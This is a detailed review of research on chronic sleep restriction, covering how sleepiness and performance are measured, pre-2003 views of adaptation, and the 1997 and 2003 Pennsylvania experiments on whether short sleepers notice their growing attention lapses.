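# Failure of self-assessment under chronic sleep restriction

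## Sleepiness, performance and how each is measured

Chronic sleep restriction means getting some sleep, but less than one needs, for several nights in a row. When healthy adults spend only four to six hours a night in bed for two weeks, their attention fails more and more often, while their ratings of their own sleepiness rise for a few days and then nearly level off. Many accounts conclude from this that tired people cannot tell how impaired they are, but whether that follows depends on what the experimenters asked and measured. The finding also raises the practical question of when to believe a tired mind's report that it is fit to carry on. Drivers, pilots and night staff often make such reports, and a brain emulation (a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would) might have to make them too.

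### Short nights and sleepless nights

Total sleep deprivation means staying awake through one or more whole nights. Kayser, Puig and Estepp observe in *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (2022) that laboratories study it more often than sleep restriction because it produces large deficits quickly, although restriction is more common in everyday life. Much of what people say about "sleep loss" in general therefore rests on experiments with total deprivation, and may not hold for someone who has slept five hours a night for a week.

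Sleep restriction experiments control only the time in bed, and participants sleep for less than that. Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, recorded brain waves all night and found that nine hours in bed gave 7.93 hours of sleep, seven gave 6.28, five gave 4.66 and three gave 2.87. The share of time in bed spent asleep rose from 88 per cent with nine hours to about 96 per cent with three. By the same proportions, a "six-hour" condition means roughly five and a half hours asleep. A rested control group with eight hours in bed sleeps for about seven, the minimum that the American sleep societies recommend for adults.

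### Sleep need and the body clock

Alertness depends on sleep need and the body clock. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe sleep need as a pressure that builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock, a pair of small cell clusters in the hypothalamus, runs on a cycle of about 24 hours and promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening and least in the early morning. Over an ordinary day, sleep need and the clock's push for wakefulness rise together and roughly cancel out, which is why people can feel much the same at noon and at eight in the evening. At night, the clock's push weakens while sleep need is still high, and people fall asleep. To a first approximation, the degree of impairment is sleep need minus the clock's push for wakefulness.

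Time awake and time of day both affected performance in an experiment in which thirteen young men stayed awake for 88 hours and took a reaction test every two hours. Their failures of attention increased with each day, yet even after three nights without sleep they did better in the daytime than at night. How people say they are doing therefore depends partly on when they are asked. Experimenters account for this by testing at fixed hours and averaging the results. A more expensive method, forced desynchrony, separates the two influences by putting participants on a schedule of days much longer or shorter than 24 hours.

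Under this account, a person who sleeps the same short night every night should also reach a new balance within a few days, worse off than before but steady, because sleep need falls faster during sleep when it is higher. Sleepiness ratings roughly follow this pattern, but performance on four or six hours in bed a night kept getting worse for two weeks. Van Dongen and Dinges conclude that sleep need, as the model describes it, cannot be the whole explanation.

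### Tests of performance

Most of the performance results come from the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), a reaction-time test that usually lasts ten minutes. Basner and Dinges (2011) set out the standard procedure in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*. The person watches an empty box on a screen. After a random wait of two to ten seconds, a millisecond counter starts running in the box. The person presses a button as fast as possible, which stops the counter and starts the next wait. The reaction time stays on the screen for the first second of that wait. A ten-minute session yields about a hundred responses. A press before the counter appears, or within 100 milliseconds of its appearance, counts as a false start. If the person doesn't press for 30 seconds, the machine sounds an alarm.

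A response that takes longer than 500 milliseconds is a lapse, and the number of lapses is the score that researchers report most often. The other main score is mean speed, calculated by dividing 1,000 by each reaction time in milliseconds and averaging the results. Averaging speeds registers general slowing without letting one very long response dominate the score, while the lapse count records the long responses. Suppose a person responds nine times in 250 milliseconds and once, after drifting off, in 5,000. The mean reaction time is 725 milliseconds, nearly three times the usual response. The speeds are nine 4.0s and one 0.2, with a mean of 3.62, about a tenth below the 4.0 of a person who never drifted off. Belenky and colleagues describe their speed score as the reciprocal of the average reaction time. Averaging first in this way would give 1.38 for the same ten responses, so speed figures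 from different laboratories need checking before anyone compares them.

Basner and Dinges compared ten ways of scoring the PVT in 31 people who stayed awake for 33 hours and 43 who spent four hours in bed on each of five nights. For each score, they calculated an effect size by dividing the average within-person change by the standard deviation of those changes. Effect sizes for the scores based on lapses and speed were 1.59 to 1.94 after the sleepless night and 0.88 to 1.21 after the five short nights. Mean and median reaction time, which many papers report, gave lower values. The analysis of the short nights left out the eight o'clock test because sleep inertia impairs performance just after waking. The PVT can therefore readily detect the effect of five nights with four hours in bed, although that effect is less uniform than the effect of a night without sleep.

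The screen shows every reaction time, so someone who takes the test several times a day has seen hundreds of their own results by evening. People in these experiments therefore report on themselves after getting far more information about their performance than a tired driver ever gets.

The PVT also has a very small practice effect, meaning that people barely improve by repeating it, because it has one signal and one response, and the random wait leaves no rhythm to learn. *Evaluation of the reliability and validity of computerized tests of attention* compared a small group's results on two days. Reaction times fell by 33 milliseconds on a continuous performance test and by 224 on the Switcher task, while the difference on the PVT was about 4 milliseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a great advantage in a study that repeats its tests for two weeks, because learning would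 otherwise hide some of the impairment.

Practice affects scores on other tests. In the digit symbol substitution test, a key pairs nine symbols with the digits 1 to 9. Symbols appear one after another, and the person enters as many matching digits as possible in a fixed time, commonly 90 seconds. The serial addition and subtraction test consists of quick mental sums with single digits and relies on working memory. Van Dongen and Dinges show that over two weeks, people with eight hours in bed got steadily better at the sums, while people with four hours hardly changed. Without the eight-hour group for comparison, the four-hour group's flat scores would have looked like proof that short sleep does no harm. Similarly, somebody on four hours a night who says "I'm scoring as well as I did last week" may be right about the score and still not realize that it would probably have improved with more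 sleep.

### Measures of sleepiness

Researchers usually measure sleepiness by asking people how sleepy they feel. On the Stanford Sleepiness Scale, people choose which of seven descriptions best fits how they feel at that moment. The form in the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort's *Stanford Sleepiness Scale* (2021) runs from 1, "feeling active and vital; alert; wide awake", through 4, "a little foggy, not at peak, let down", to 6, which includes "fighting sleep" and "woozy", and 7, at which the person is close to dreaming and losing the struggle to stay awake. Some descriptions cover more than sleepiness. Level 2 begins "could function at a high level", which is a claim about ability, and level 5 includes "slowed down". Because each level combines several phrases, nobody can tell whether a person who picks 2 did so because they felt able to function well or because another phrase fit.

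The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale has nine points and is more narrowly about sleepiness. *Validation of the Colombian version of the Karolinska sleepiness scale* reports that its inventors, Åkerstedt and Gillberg, checked it on eight men against recordings of brain waves and eye movements, and originally labelled only the odd numbers. Later versions label all nine. In the version that Danish police officers filled in for *Self-Reported Sleepiness after 2, 4, and 7 Consecutive Night Shifts*, 3 is "alert", 6 is "some signs of sleepiness", 7 is "sleepy, but no effort to keep awake" and 9 is "very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep". Physical signs, such as slow rolling of the eyes, tend to appear around 7. The upper end of the scale describes the effort of staying awake, and none of the labels mention mistakes.

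These ratings do correlate with performance. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* cites a study in which sixteen women rated their sleepiness eight times a day for three days. Higher ratings went with slower reactions, more lapses and more signs of drowsiness in their brain waves, at a correlation of 0.56. The ratings therefore accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation, which is respectable for a single question but leaves most of it unexplained. *Awareness of sleepiness* (2021) reports that ratings followed impairment closely within one person over time but only modestly from one person to another, so two people with the same rating may be impaired to different degrees.

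Sleep latency tests measure how quickly a person falls asleep, so they don't rely on self-report. *Recommended protocols for the Multiple Sleep Latency Test* (Krahn, Arand and colleagues, 2021) describes five trials in a day, at two-hour intervals. In each trial, the patient lies down in a dark, quiet room and is told to let sleep come, while electrodes show when it does. The trial ends after 20 minutes if the patient has not fallen asleep. The score is the average time to fall asleep across the day's trials, and a lower score means greater sleepiness. Doctors let the patient sleep for another 15 minutes because they are looking for the early dreaming sleep typical of narcolepsy. In sleep restriction studies, this extra sleep would interfere with the restriction, so Belenky and colleagues ran only two trials a day and woke people as soon as they had passed beyond the lightest stage of sleep.

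The companion Maintenance of Wakefulness Test reverses the instruction, asking the patient to try to stay awake in dull surroundings. Krahn and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.41 between the two tests, so falling asleep easily when allowed to is apparently different from being unable to resist sleep. If two electrode-based tests of sleepiness can differ that much, a gap between how sleepy a person feels and how many signals they miss is less surprising, and it need not mean that the person has misjudged their sleepiness.

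### Sleepiness ratings, performance estimates and error awareness

People can report on their own condition in at least three ways, which discussions of tiredness often conflate. A sleepiness rating is a person's report of how sleepy they feel. A performance estimate is their judgment of how well they performed or will perform. Error awareness is consciously noticing a mistake just after making it, and experimenters usually test for it by asking people to press an extra key whenever they think they have made one.

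These abilities can vary independently. A nurse may feel very sleepy after a run of night shifts and still catch every slip. Another may miss slips as they happen but correctly estimate that their work is poor, just from knowing how little they have slept. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* explains that people often adjust after mistakes they never consciously noticed, so an observer cannot infer error awareness from behaviour. The kind of sleep loss may also matter. In a doctoral thesis, Boardman (2022) found that error awareness fell after restricted sleep but not after total sleep deprivation. If further studies confirm this, experiments that keep people up all night would overestimate how well people on chronically short sleep notice their mistakes.

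A performance estimate can be checked against the measured result, and calibration is how closely the two match. A person who predicts 8 correct answers out of 10 and gets 5 is overconfident by 3. Response bias is a tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of actual performance. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an old observation that some people are nearly always confident and others seldom are. Calibration and response bias are easy to confuse with only one day of data. The three invented people below each score 8 when rested and 5 when short of sleep.

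| | Prediction when rested (score 8) | Prediction when short of sleep (score 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 10 | 7 |

Anna's estimates are accurate until she gets tired, which is when accuracy would matter. Ben says 5 every day, so he looks like an excellent judge of his own tiredness if he is tested only when he is tired. Carla's predictions are two points too high both times, which is response bias, but they fall by three when her score falls by three. A supervisor who had to rely on one of them would do best to choose Carla and subtract two, but would have chosen Ben after comparing estimates with results on a single tired day. The problem can persist in statistical analysis. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that response bias can distort an ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy.

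A count of lapses cannot show that a sleepiness rating is wrong, because a 4 on the Stanford scale does not correspond to any number of lapses. If ratings level off while lapses keep rising, a person who relied only on how sleepy they felt would be misled about their performance. But a sleepiness rating is not a claim about performance, so to test whether people misjudge their performance, researchers have to ask them to estimate it and then compare the estimate with their score.

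## What was believed before 2003 about living on less sleep

### Reasons to expect adaptation

Before 2003 it was reasonable to think that most adults could get used to five or six hours of sleep, because many people already seemed to manage it. In a survey of more than 1.1 million Americans by Kripke and colleagues, about a fifth said they slept 6.5 hours or less (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, *Sleep debt*, 2003). Those who slept 6.5 to 7.4 hours had a lower risk of dying than those who slept 7.5 to 8.4.

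*The Operational Consequences of Sleep Deprivation and Sleep Deficit* (Johnson and Naitoh, 1974) quotes an account by Pai of wartime greater London, where sirens and air raids broke the sleep of most of eight million people for nearly six years. Pai knew of no clinical or statistical evidence that lack of sleep had disabled any appreciable number of normal people, and concluded that most could manage on six hours, five or even fewer. But nobody had tested Londoners' attention, and a person can miss many signals in an attention test without becoming a medical case.

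Theory also gave reason for optimism. The standard model of sleep need predicts that, on constant short nights, the need settles at a new level. Van Dongen and colleagues calculate that this would be about 133 per cent of the rested level with four hours in bed, and only 112 per cent with six.

### The restriction studies of the 1970s and 1980s

Webb and Agnew's 1974 study did the most to support this view. As Johnson and Naitoh describe it, 16 young adults cut their sleep to 5.5 hours a night for 60 days. (A later review gives the number as 15.) They took a word memory test, an addition test and Wilkinson's auditory vigilance test, which involves listening for occasional signals. Only the vigilance test showed a significant decline, with detections falling slightly but steadily. Memory, addition and mood did not decline significantly. Webb and Agnew attributed the drop in detections to a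 loss of willingness rather than of vigilance, and concluded that people who normally sleep seven or eight hours can live on five or six for two months with little or no harm.

Boredom was a possible explanation, since anyone might tire of a dull test over 60 days. But participants reported drowsiness most often in the first week, and the time they took to fall asleep at night stopped shortening after that week, while their detections on the test kept falling. This looks like a faint version of the pattern that made the 2003 experiments famous. Separating boredom from sleep loss would require a rested group that took the same tests just as often.

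Friedmann and colleagues (1977) studied the effects of cutting sleep gradually. Johnson and Naitoh, whose laboratory took part, give early results for the first four participants, who were two couples. One couple went from eight hours of sleep a night to about five over seven months, and the other went to about four and a half over eight months. Their addition and word memory scores did not fall, though an incomplete analysis showed some decline in vigilance. Their fatigue began to rise once they had given up an hour and a half of sleep, and all four stopped because they felt too tired.

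The two men reported no significant change in their graduate work, and the two women did not feel that short sleep caused problems in their jobs. At that stage, these self-reports were the only evidence that their work had not suffered, and they are hardly independent evidence if tired people misjudge themselves. Naitoh, Kelly and Englund (1990), summarizing the research on gradual sleep reduction in *Health Effects of Sleep Deprivation*, later wrote that objective performance at school and work had not suffered, although participants had trouble staying alert while driving.

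Six months after the experiment, one of the couples was still choosing to sleep about six hours a night. Johnson and Naitoh took such lasting changes as a sign of adaptation, but the changes may equally show that people can alter their habits without altering how much sleep they need.

Horne and Wilkinson (1985) measured both vigilance and brain-wave signs of sleepiness, paying particular attention to practice effects. According to Van Dongen and colleagues, Horne and Wilkinson, too, concluded that chronic sleep restriction had little adverse effect on either measure.

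Other results with Wilkinson's tests were less reassuring. In one experiment that Johnson and Naitoh review, six people spent full days on vigilance and addition tests after nights of different lengths. Five hours of sleep did not impair them on the first day but did on the second. In a follow-up, four hours a night for four nights reduced detections and completed sums, and the effect grew from day to day. Memory for strings of digits, however, was better than at the start. Whether short sleep appeared harmful depended heavily on the test. Wilkinson thought that other researchers had found no effect because their tests were too short and did not form part of a working day.

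Scores can also stay flat because people try harder. Johnson and Naitoh compare performance to the body's core temperature, which barely changes on a hot day because sweating and blood flow to the skin hold it steady. They suspected that the two couples' fatigue came partly from the effort of keeping up their scores. On this view, people can feel worse while scoring the same because they are working harder to reach that score.

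Van Dongen and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the studies of this period. Most experimenters did not keep participants in a laboratory, so they could not be sure that participants slept no more than they were supposed to or avoided caffeine. Many also tested participants rarely or used insensitive tests. Unreported naps or coffee could make five and a half hours of sleep look harmless.

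Carskadon and Dement (1981), in *Cumulative effects of sleep restriction on daytime sleepiness*, measured only sleepiness, using both self-ratings and tests of how quickly participants fell asleep. Ten young adults spent ten hours in bed on each of three nights and then five hours on each of seven. Their ratings on the Stanford scale rose at once and levelled off after four days, and ratings on a second scale also levelled off after the fourth short night. The sleep latency tests showed no change until the second day, but participants then fell asleep faster and faster through to the seventh. Self-rated sleepiness had therefore stopped rising while a physiological measure of it was still increasing. The study included no performance test, so it could not show whether participants were also making more mistakes than their ratings would suggest.

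### Core sleep and sleep debt

In his 1988 book *Why We Sleep*, James Horne proposed a theory that fit the reassuring results. He divided the night into core sleep, which "repairs the effects of waking wear and tear on the cerebrum", and optional sleep, which fills the remaining hours of darkness. Core sleep comes first and is rich in slow-wave sleep, the deep stage in which large, slow waves dominate the recording. Horne first estimated core sleep at four to five hours a night. By 2002, after experiments had shown growing impairment at that level, he raised this to six hours of good, uninterrupted sleep for most adults.

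Horne's case also drew on how people make up for lost sleep. Johnson and Naitoh report that people who had stayed awake for up to 264 hours recovered completely after three nights' sleep. At eight hours a night, 264 hours awake means 88 hours of missed sleep, most of which could not be regained in three nights. Slow-wave sleep is the kind that reliably increases on the first recovery night. On short nights, Carskadon and Dement's participants lost dreaming sleep and the lighter stage 2, but no slow-wave sleep. If the brain preserves slow-wave sleep but not the other kinds, perhaps it can do without them.

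A weakness of this argument is that slow-wave sleep is concentrated in the first hours of the night, so anyone who cuts a night short mostly loses other kinds of sleep, whether or not those matter. Johnson and Naitoh also describe a more direct test. Twelve young navy men went two nights without sleep. For the next two nights, four of them slept normally, four got no dreaming sleep and four got none of the deepest stage. All three groups recovered equally well on tests of addition, memory and vigilance, so the amount of sleep seemed to matter more than the kind. With only four men in each group, this is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that slow-wave sleep has a special role.

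The rival idea was sleep debt. Nathaniel Kleitman used the phrase in 1963 to describe what happens when people go to bed later but still get up at the same time. They become sleepier and less alert, and some "liquidate the debt" by sleeping longer at weekends. Guzzetti and Banks note in *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* (2022) that Webb and Agnew also wrote of a sleep debt to explain why people slept longer after nights of two or four hours. The term became widely used, but Van Dongen and colleagues found no definition of it in the standard textbooks.

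Sleep debt has to be measured against a required amount of sleep, and the two ideas disagree about that amount. A week of five-hour nights leaves people 21 hours short if they need eight hours a night, but creates no debt if they need only a five-hour core. Van Dongen and colleagues regard this threshold as the only critical difference between the two positions.

The choice of threshold can also create the appearance of adaptation. Drake and colleagues (2001) compared three ways of losing what they counted as eight hours of sleep: one night with none, two nights with four hours in bed, and four nights with six. Performance was worst after the sleepless night and best after the four six-hour nights, and they concluded that people adapt when they lose sleep slowly. Van Dongen and colleagues reply that this conclusion holds only if everyone needs exactly eight hours in bed and each lost hour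 counts equally. If the real requirement was seven hours, the three groups would have lost seven, six and four hours, and the same ranking would appear without any adaptation.

Before 2003, the usual worry was that tired people would be too pessimistic about themselves. Horne allowed that losing optional sleep might make people somewhat sleepy in the daytime, but without the impairment that comes from losing core sleep. On his theory, people sleeping six hours could therefore feel worse than they performed. Naitoh and colleagues held a similar view in 1990. They called tiredness and sleepiness an early warning that comes long before job performance suffers, and they thought that anxiety about lost sleep led people to mistake minor symptoms for serious harm.

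Johnson and Naitoh quote one dissenter, Harold Williams, an army sleep researcher who thought that a dangerous shortage of sleep could develop without any obvious warning. Williams compared the sleep-starved man to a pilot short of oxygen, who feels competent and "wonders why others seem concerned about his efficiency". This comparison is an observer's impression, and it does not distinguish several nights of short sleep from a night or two of none.

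### The 1997 experiment

Dinges, Pack, Williams and colleagues (1997), in *Cumulative sleepiness, mood disturbance, and psychomotor vigilance performance decrements during a week*, measured both sleepiness and performance, using a sensitive performance test. Sixteen healthy young adults cut their sleep by a third, to an average of 4.98 hours a night, for seven consecutive nights. They slept in the laboratory, where staff and activity monitors tracked when they were asleep and awake. At 10 a.m., 4 p.m. and 10 p.m., they rated their sleepiness on the Stanford scale, filled in a mood questionnaire and took the PVT, a memory test and a serial addition test. Once a day they rated their stress and mental exhaustion. They also reported any physical, emotional or cognitive problems, which was the closest they came to judging their own functioning.

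Almost every measure worsened over the week. Participants felt sleepier, more tired, more confused and more tense, and their PVT lapses became more frequent and longer. Time of day affected ratings and lapses but did not change how they built up from day to day.

Ratings and performance followed broadly the same course, without the divergence for which this line of research later became known. Ratings tended to change about a day before performance did, and both changed most in the first two and last two days of the week. Dinges and colleagues concluded that sleepiness had not reached a steady state. If anything, the result favoured the early-warning view, since participants felt the effect of short sleep before it showed fully in their scores.

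It also disagreed with Carskadon and Dement, whose participants' ratings had levelled off after four days on a similar amount of sleep. With ten people in one experiment and sixteen in the other, chance could account for the difference. The slower change in the middle of the week also suggests that an apparent plateau may be temporary. Herscovitch and Broughton (1981) had studied Stanford ratings alongside an hour-long vigilance test, but in only seven students over five short nights, so the experiment could easily have ended during such a slowdown.

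Dinges and colleagues found that the daily rise in lapses correlated at −0.95 with the daily fall in sleep latencies in Carskadon and Dement's earlier study. However, the correlation compares the day-by-day course of the two measures in different groups over about a week, and any two measures that worsen steadily will correlate closely. It cannot show that the people who fell asleep fastest also lapsed most.

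In the participants who provided further data, sleepiness and poor performance continued beyond the seventh day of restriction, and recovery appeared to take two full nights of sleep. In Carskadon and Dement's experiment, sleepiness returned to normal after one ten-hour night.

The experiment lasted only a week and tested only one amount of sleep, so it left the main questions open. Lapses rose for seven days, but they might have kept rising or levelled off after that. The ratings, which changed a day ahead of the lapses in the first week, might have stopped changing in the second. Because everyone slept about five hours a night, the results could not show whether six would have been enough, as Horne came to believe. The experiment also had no rested group living under the same routine, so some of the decline could have come from boredom, the explanation Webb and Agnew had favoured.

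An experiment with several doses of sleep could also test people's ratings of their own sleepiness. If people sleeping four hours a night had far more lapses of attention than people sleeping six, but both groups said they were about equally sleepy, their ratings would be a poor guide to how much sleep they could safely lose, even if they reported honestly how they felt.

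## The 2003 Pennsylvania experiment: two weeks at four, six or eight hours

Dinges's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania published an experiment of this kind six years later. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) kept healthy adults on four, six or eight hours in bed for fourteen nights, twice the length of the 1997 study. They also compared them with people who had gone three nights without sleep. It became one of the best-known experiments in sleep research. A blogger who tried the four-hour schedule wrote in *The Effects on Cognition of Sleeping 4 Hours per Night* that the paper had more than 2,700 citations, and linked it to a popular belief that two weeks of six-hour nights cause significant impairment and that people don't notice. The data support that belief better for four hours than for six, and the claim that people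 don't notice is based on sleepiness ratings.

### The groups and the schedule

Forty-eight adults aged 21 to 38 took part, 35 of them in the restriction experiment. After three days with eight hours in bed, researchers randomly assigned 13 people to four hours in bed a night, 13 to six hours and 9 to eight hours. Everyone got up at 7.30 a.m. The eight-hour group went to bed at 11.30 p.m., the six-hour group at 1.30 a.m. and the four-hour group at 3.30 a.m. Staff watched the participants around the clock and allowed no other sleep. Three recovery days followed.

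The other 13 people stayed awake for 88 hours in a separate experiment. Bower wrote in *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost*, a news report of the time, that people were randomly assigned to this condition too, but randomization covered only the three sleep doses. Differences between the four-, six- and eight-hour groups are therefore due to the dose, apart from chance variation. Comparisons with the sleepless group are somewhat less reliable, because its members may have differed from the others in ways that nobody controlled.

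Participants took the PVT, the digit symbol test and the serial addition and subtraction test every two hours while awake, and rated themselves on the Stanford and Karolinska scales. In *Sleep debt*, their review of the same year, Van Dongen and colleagues explain that they averaged each day's lapses over the tests from 9.30 a.m. to 11.30 p.m., when all three groups were awake. This makes the comparison fair but excludes the small hours, when only the shorter sleepers were awake and the body clock promotes alertness least. The averages therefore probably understate the four-hour group's impairment slightly.

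Electrode recordings, complete for 23 of the 35 participants, showed that people slept for 97 per cent of a four-hour night, 91 per cent of a six-hour night and 84 per cent of an eight-hour night. That is about 3.9 and 5.5 hours of sleep for the two restricted groups and 6.7 hours for the rested control group.

### Performance at each dose

Performance fell further on four hours of sleep than on six, and it kept falling in both groups. Banks and Dinges (2007), in *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction*, report that on the seventh day the six-hour group averaged 6 lapses per ten-minute test and the four-hour group nearly 8, or roughly 6% and 8% of the hundred or so responses in a test. The increase in lapses over the two weeks was statistically clear in both groups, and the difference between the groups was significant, though not overwhelmingly (P = 0.036).

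The experimenters also worked out how many nights without sleep would have caused the same impairment. *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a digest of the paper by the scheduling company Soon, lists the equivalent for each test.

| Test | After 14 nights with six hours in bed | After 14 nights with four hours in bed |
|---|---|---|
| PVT lapses | Like one night without sleep | Like two nights without sleep |
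| Digit symbol substitution | Like one night without sleep | Like two nights without sleep |
| Serial addition and subtraction | No equivalent given | Like one night without sleep |

The paper's abstract combines the results for the four- and six-hour groups, stating that six hours or less produced deficits equivalent to "up to 2 nights of total sleep deprivation". The two-night figure is true of the four-hour group on two of the three tests. Readers could easily miss the "up to", and Bower told the public that both groups had declined about as much as people two days into the total sleep deprivation experiment. Four years later Banks and Dinges, one of whom had helped to run the experiment, wrote that both four- and six-hour nights brought impairment to the level of one, two "and even 3 nights" without sleep. For somebody who sleeps six hours, the defensible figure is one night, which is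 still a serious impairment.

PubMed lists a June 2004 erratum to the paper, and Soon advises treating any single figure from the original as subject to it. The broad pattern depends on more than one figure, since the rate of change over the two weeks differed between the doses on all three tests, with P values from 0.006 to 0.037.

The eight-hour group improved with practice on both the digit symbol test and the sums, so weariness with the laboratory or the tests cannot explain the restricted groups' poor scores, though it might explain those in Webb and Agnew's study. The PVT equivalences are also a little more reliable than the others, because practice hardly affects PVT scores, unlike scores on the other tests. By the end of the two weeks, each participant had taken each test over a hundred times, several times more often than anyone in the 88-hour experiment.

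It is less clear whether the eight-hour group declined. Soon reports a slope for lapses indistinguishable from zero (P = 0.45). But in *Sleep debt*, Van Dongen and colleagues analyse the same people day by day and find a tiny but statistically significant rise (P = 0.013). Two reasonable methods can disagree like this when the change is small and the data come from only nine people. If the rise was real, eight hours in bed was slightly too little for this group. The experimenters acknowledged this possibility and noted that it would make their estimates of the harm too low.

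### Sleepiness ratings over the fortnight

Sleepiness ratings, by contrast, rose as soon as the short nights began and increased only slightly after that. According to Soon, fourteen nights at either four or six hours raised the Stanford rating by about 1 point on its seven-point scale, while 88 hours awake raised it by more than 2.

The experimenters summarized the shape of each curve with a number. A value of 1 means a straight line, and a value near 0 means an early jump followed by very little change. Banks and Dinges report a value close to 1 for PVT lapses. Soon reports 0.24 for the Stanford ratings and 0.16 for the Karolinska ratings under restriction, against 0.86 and 0.81 during total sleep deprivation. If the number is an exponent applied to the count of days, as is common for such curves, then a value of 0.24 means that about half of the fortnight's rise in the Stanford rating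 came on the first day and about three quarters within four days. With a straight-line rise, the figure at four days would have been 29 per cent.

In the same laboratory, scores on the same two scales kept rising in people who had no sleep but levelled off in people who had some, so reaching the top of the scales can't explain the levelling off. A rise of one point on a seven-point scale also leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

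The other half of the finding, that the four-hour and six-hour groups gave similar ratings, has weaker support than its fame suggests. The difference between the two groups' slopes had P = 0.75 on the Stanford scale and P = 0.22 on the Karolinska. With 13 people in each group, the Karolinska result is quite compatible with a real but modest difference. The difference in lapses between the same groups had P = 0.036, not far below the usual 0.05 threshold. A direct test of whether dose affected lapses more than it affected ratings would be stronger evidence than this contrast between a significant result and a nonsignificant one. The flattening is better supported because it appears on both scales, with estimates many standard errors below 1.

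The sleepless group allows a rough check of how far the ratings understated the impairment. Its Stanford ratings rose nearly in a straight line, by a little over 2 points after three missed nights, so one missed night should add roughly 0.7 of a point and two about 1.4. The six-hour group performed like people who had missed one night and rated themselves about 1 point sleepier than usual, so by this comparison they did not under-report their sleepiness. The four-hour group performed like people who had missed two nights, but their ratings also rose by only about 1 point, less than the expected 1.4. The exact differences are unreliable because the inputs are rounded and the comparison is between different people. Still, these figures do not support the common view that six-hour sleepers feel fine while performing terribly.

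The trend in how they felt misled both groups. Someone who compared how they felt on day four with how they felt on day fourteen would have concluded that they had got used to the short sleep, but their lapses had kept rising over those ten days at much the same rate as before.

The experimenters drew a stronger conclusion, that "subjects were largely unaware of these increasing cognitive deficits". Banks and Dinges went further and wrote that people overestimate their readiness to perform. Both claims are about how people estimate their performance, but the evidence for them is ratings of sleepiness. Banks and Dinges also describe those ratings slightly inconsistently. In the body of their review, they describe the restricted groups as feeling "only moderately sleepy", but under the chart of the same data they write "only slightly sleepy".

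### Brain waves during sleep and waking

People's brain activity at night also changed early on, then showed no further build-up. The standard physiological marker of sleep need is delta power, the strength of the slow waves the brain produces in deep sleep. These waves are stronger after a long time awake and fade as sleep proceeds. If four-hour nights left a growing need for sleep unmet, delta power should have risen from night to night.

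Delta power changed when the short nights began but very little after that, with no significant trend in any group over the fourteen nights. After 88 hours awake, by contrast, delta power in the first four hours of recovery sleep reached 172 per cent of its normal level, well above the average for the four-hour group. The four-hour group did, however, enter dreaming sleep about 2.2 minutes sooner with each day, or half an hour sooner by the end.

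Recordings of waking brain activity gave a similar result. Every two hours, participants stared at a dot for five minutes while electrodes recorded theta waves, a slower rhythm that strengthens with sleep need. In the late-morning recordings, Van Dongen and colleagues found no sign that theta rose more in the four-hour group than in the eight-hour group. They had usable recordings from only six people per group, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the theta readings fit the standard model of sleep need, while attention lapses departed further from it over the two weeks. Van Dongen and colleagues inferred that another, unidentified process must govern alertness over many days of short sleep.

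Later work supports the night-time result. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction*, which compared steady and variable short-sleep schedules in young adults, found little evidence that the drive for sleep builds up from night to night or from one run of short nights to the next.

These recordings also bear on Horne's idea of core sleep. Banks and Dinges report that the four-hour group lost more than two hours of the lighter stage 2 sleep and 47 minutes of dreaming sleep each night, while the six-hour group lost about an hour of stage 2 sleep and 24 minutes of dreaming sleep. Neither group lost a significant amount of slow-wave sleep, the part Horne thought essential, yet performance declined in both. That is hard to reconcile with his original core of four to five hours. His revised figure of six hours is harder to test with these data, because people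 with six hours in bed slept for about five and a half, and he could reply that they fell short of the core.

Falling asleep at once and sleeping deeply on short nights gives a person no grounds for thinking that the body has made up for the lost sleep. The participants' self-ratings, however, followed much the same course as their brain waves, so the ratings may have accurately reflected something real that levelled off, though not what was causing the lapses.

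### Cumulative excess wakefulness

The comparison with total sleep deprivation puzzled the experimenters. A person who needs eight hours a night loses 24 hours of sleep over three sleepless nights and 56 over fourteen four-hour nights. If impairment were proportional to this sleep debt, the four-hour group should have been more than twice as impaired as people who had been awake for 88 hours. According to Soon, the four-hour group's deficits never exceeded theirs.

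The experimenters proposed counting waking hours instead. On their account, a person can stay awake for a certain time each day without lasting cost, and every hour beyond that adds to a running total that they called cumulative excess wakefulness. Fitting this idea to the lapses in all four conditions gave a limit of 15.84 hours, with a standard error of 0.73. On a night of restricted sleep, the excess for that day is

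24 − 15.84 − hours slept.

If time in bed is counted as sleep, four hours a night produces 4.16 hours of excess wakefulness a day, or 58 hours over fourteen days. Six hours a night produces 2.16 hours a day, or 30 hours over the same period.

The scheme depends on calculating excess wakefulness differently for total deprivation. Someone who never goes to bed gets the 15.84-hour allowance only once, at the start, and every hour awake after that is excess. By the end of the day after one missed night, a person has been awake for 40 hours, about 24 of them excess. After two missed nights the figures are 64 and 48, and after three they are 88 and 72.

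| Condition | Sleep lost, if the need is 8 hours | Excess wakefulness | Measured PVT impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nights, eight hours in bed | 0 hours | 2 hours | Little or none |
| 14 nights, six hours in bed | 28 hours | 30 hours | Like one missed night |
| 14 nights, four hours in bed | 56 hours | 58 hours | Like two missed nights |
| One missed night | 8 hours | 24 hours | |
| Two missed nights | 16 hours | 48 hours | |
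| Three missed nights | 24 hours | 72 hours | |

The six-hour group lost 28 hours of sleep, which would put it beyond three missed nights, but it performed like people who had missed one. Excess wakefulness predicts the results better. The six-hour group accumulated 30 hours of it, a quarter of the way from one missed night to two, and the four-hour group accumulated 58 hours, a little under halfway from two to three. Both of these predictions are slightly too high, but they are close and put the groups in the right order.

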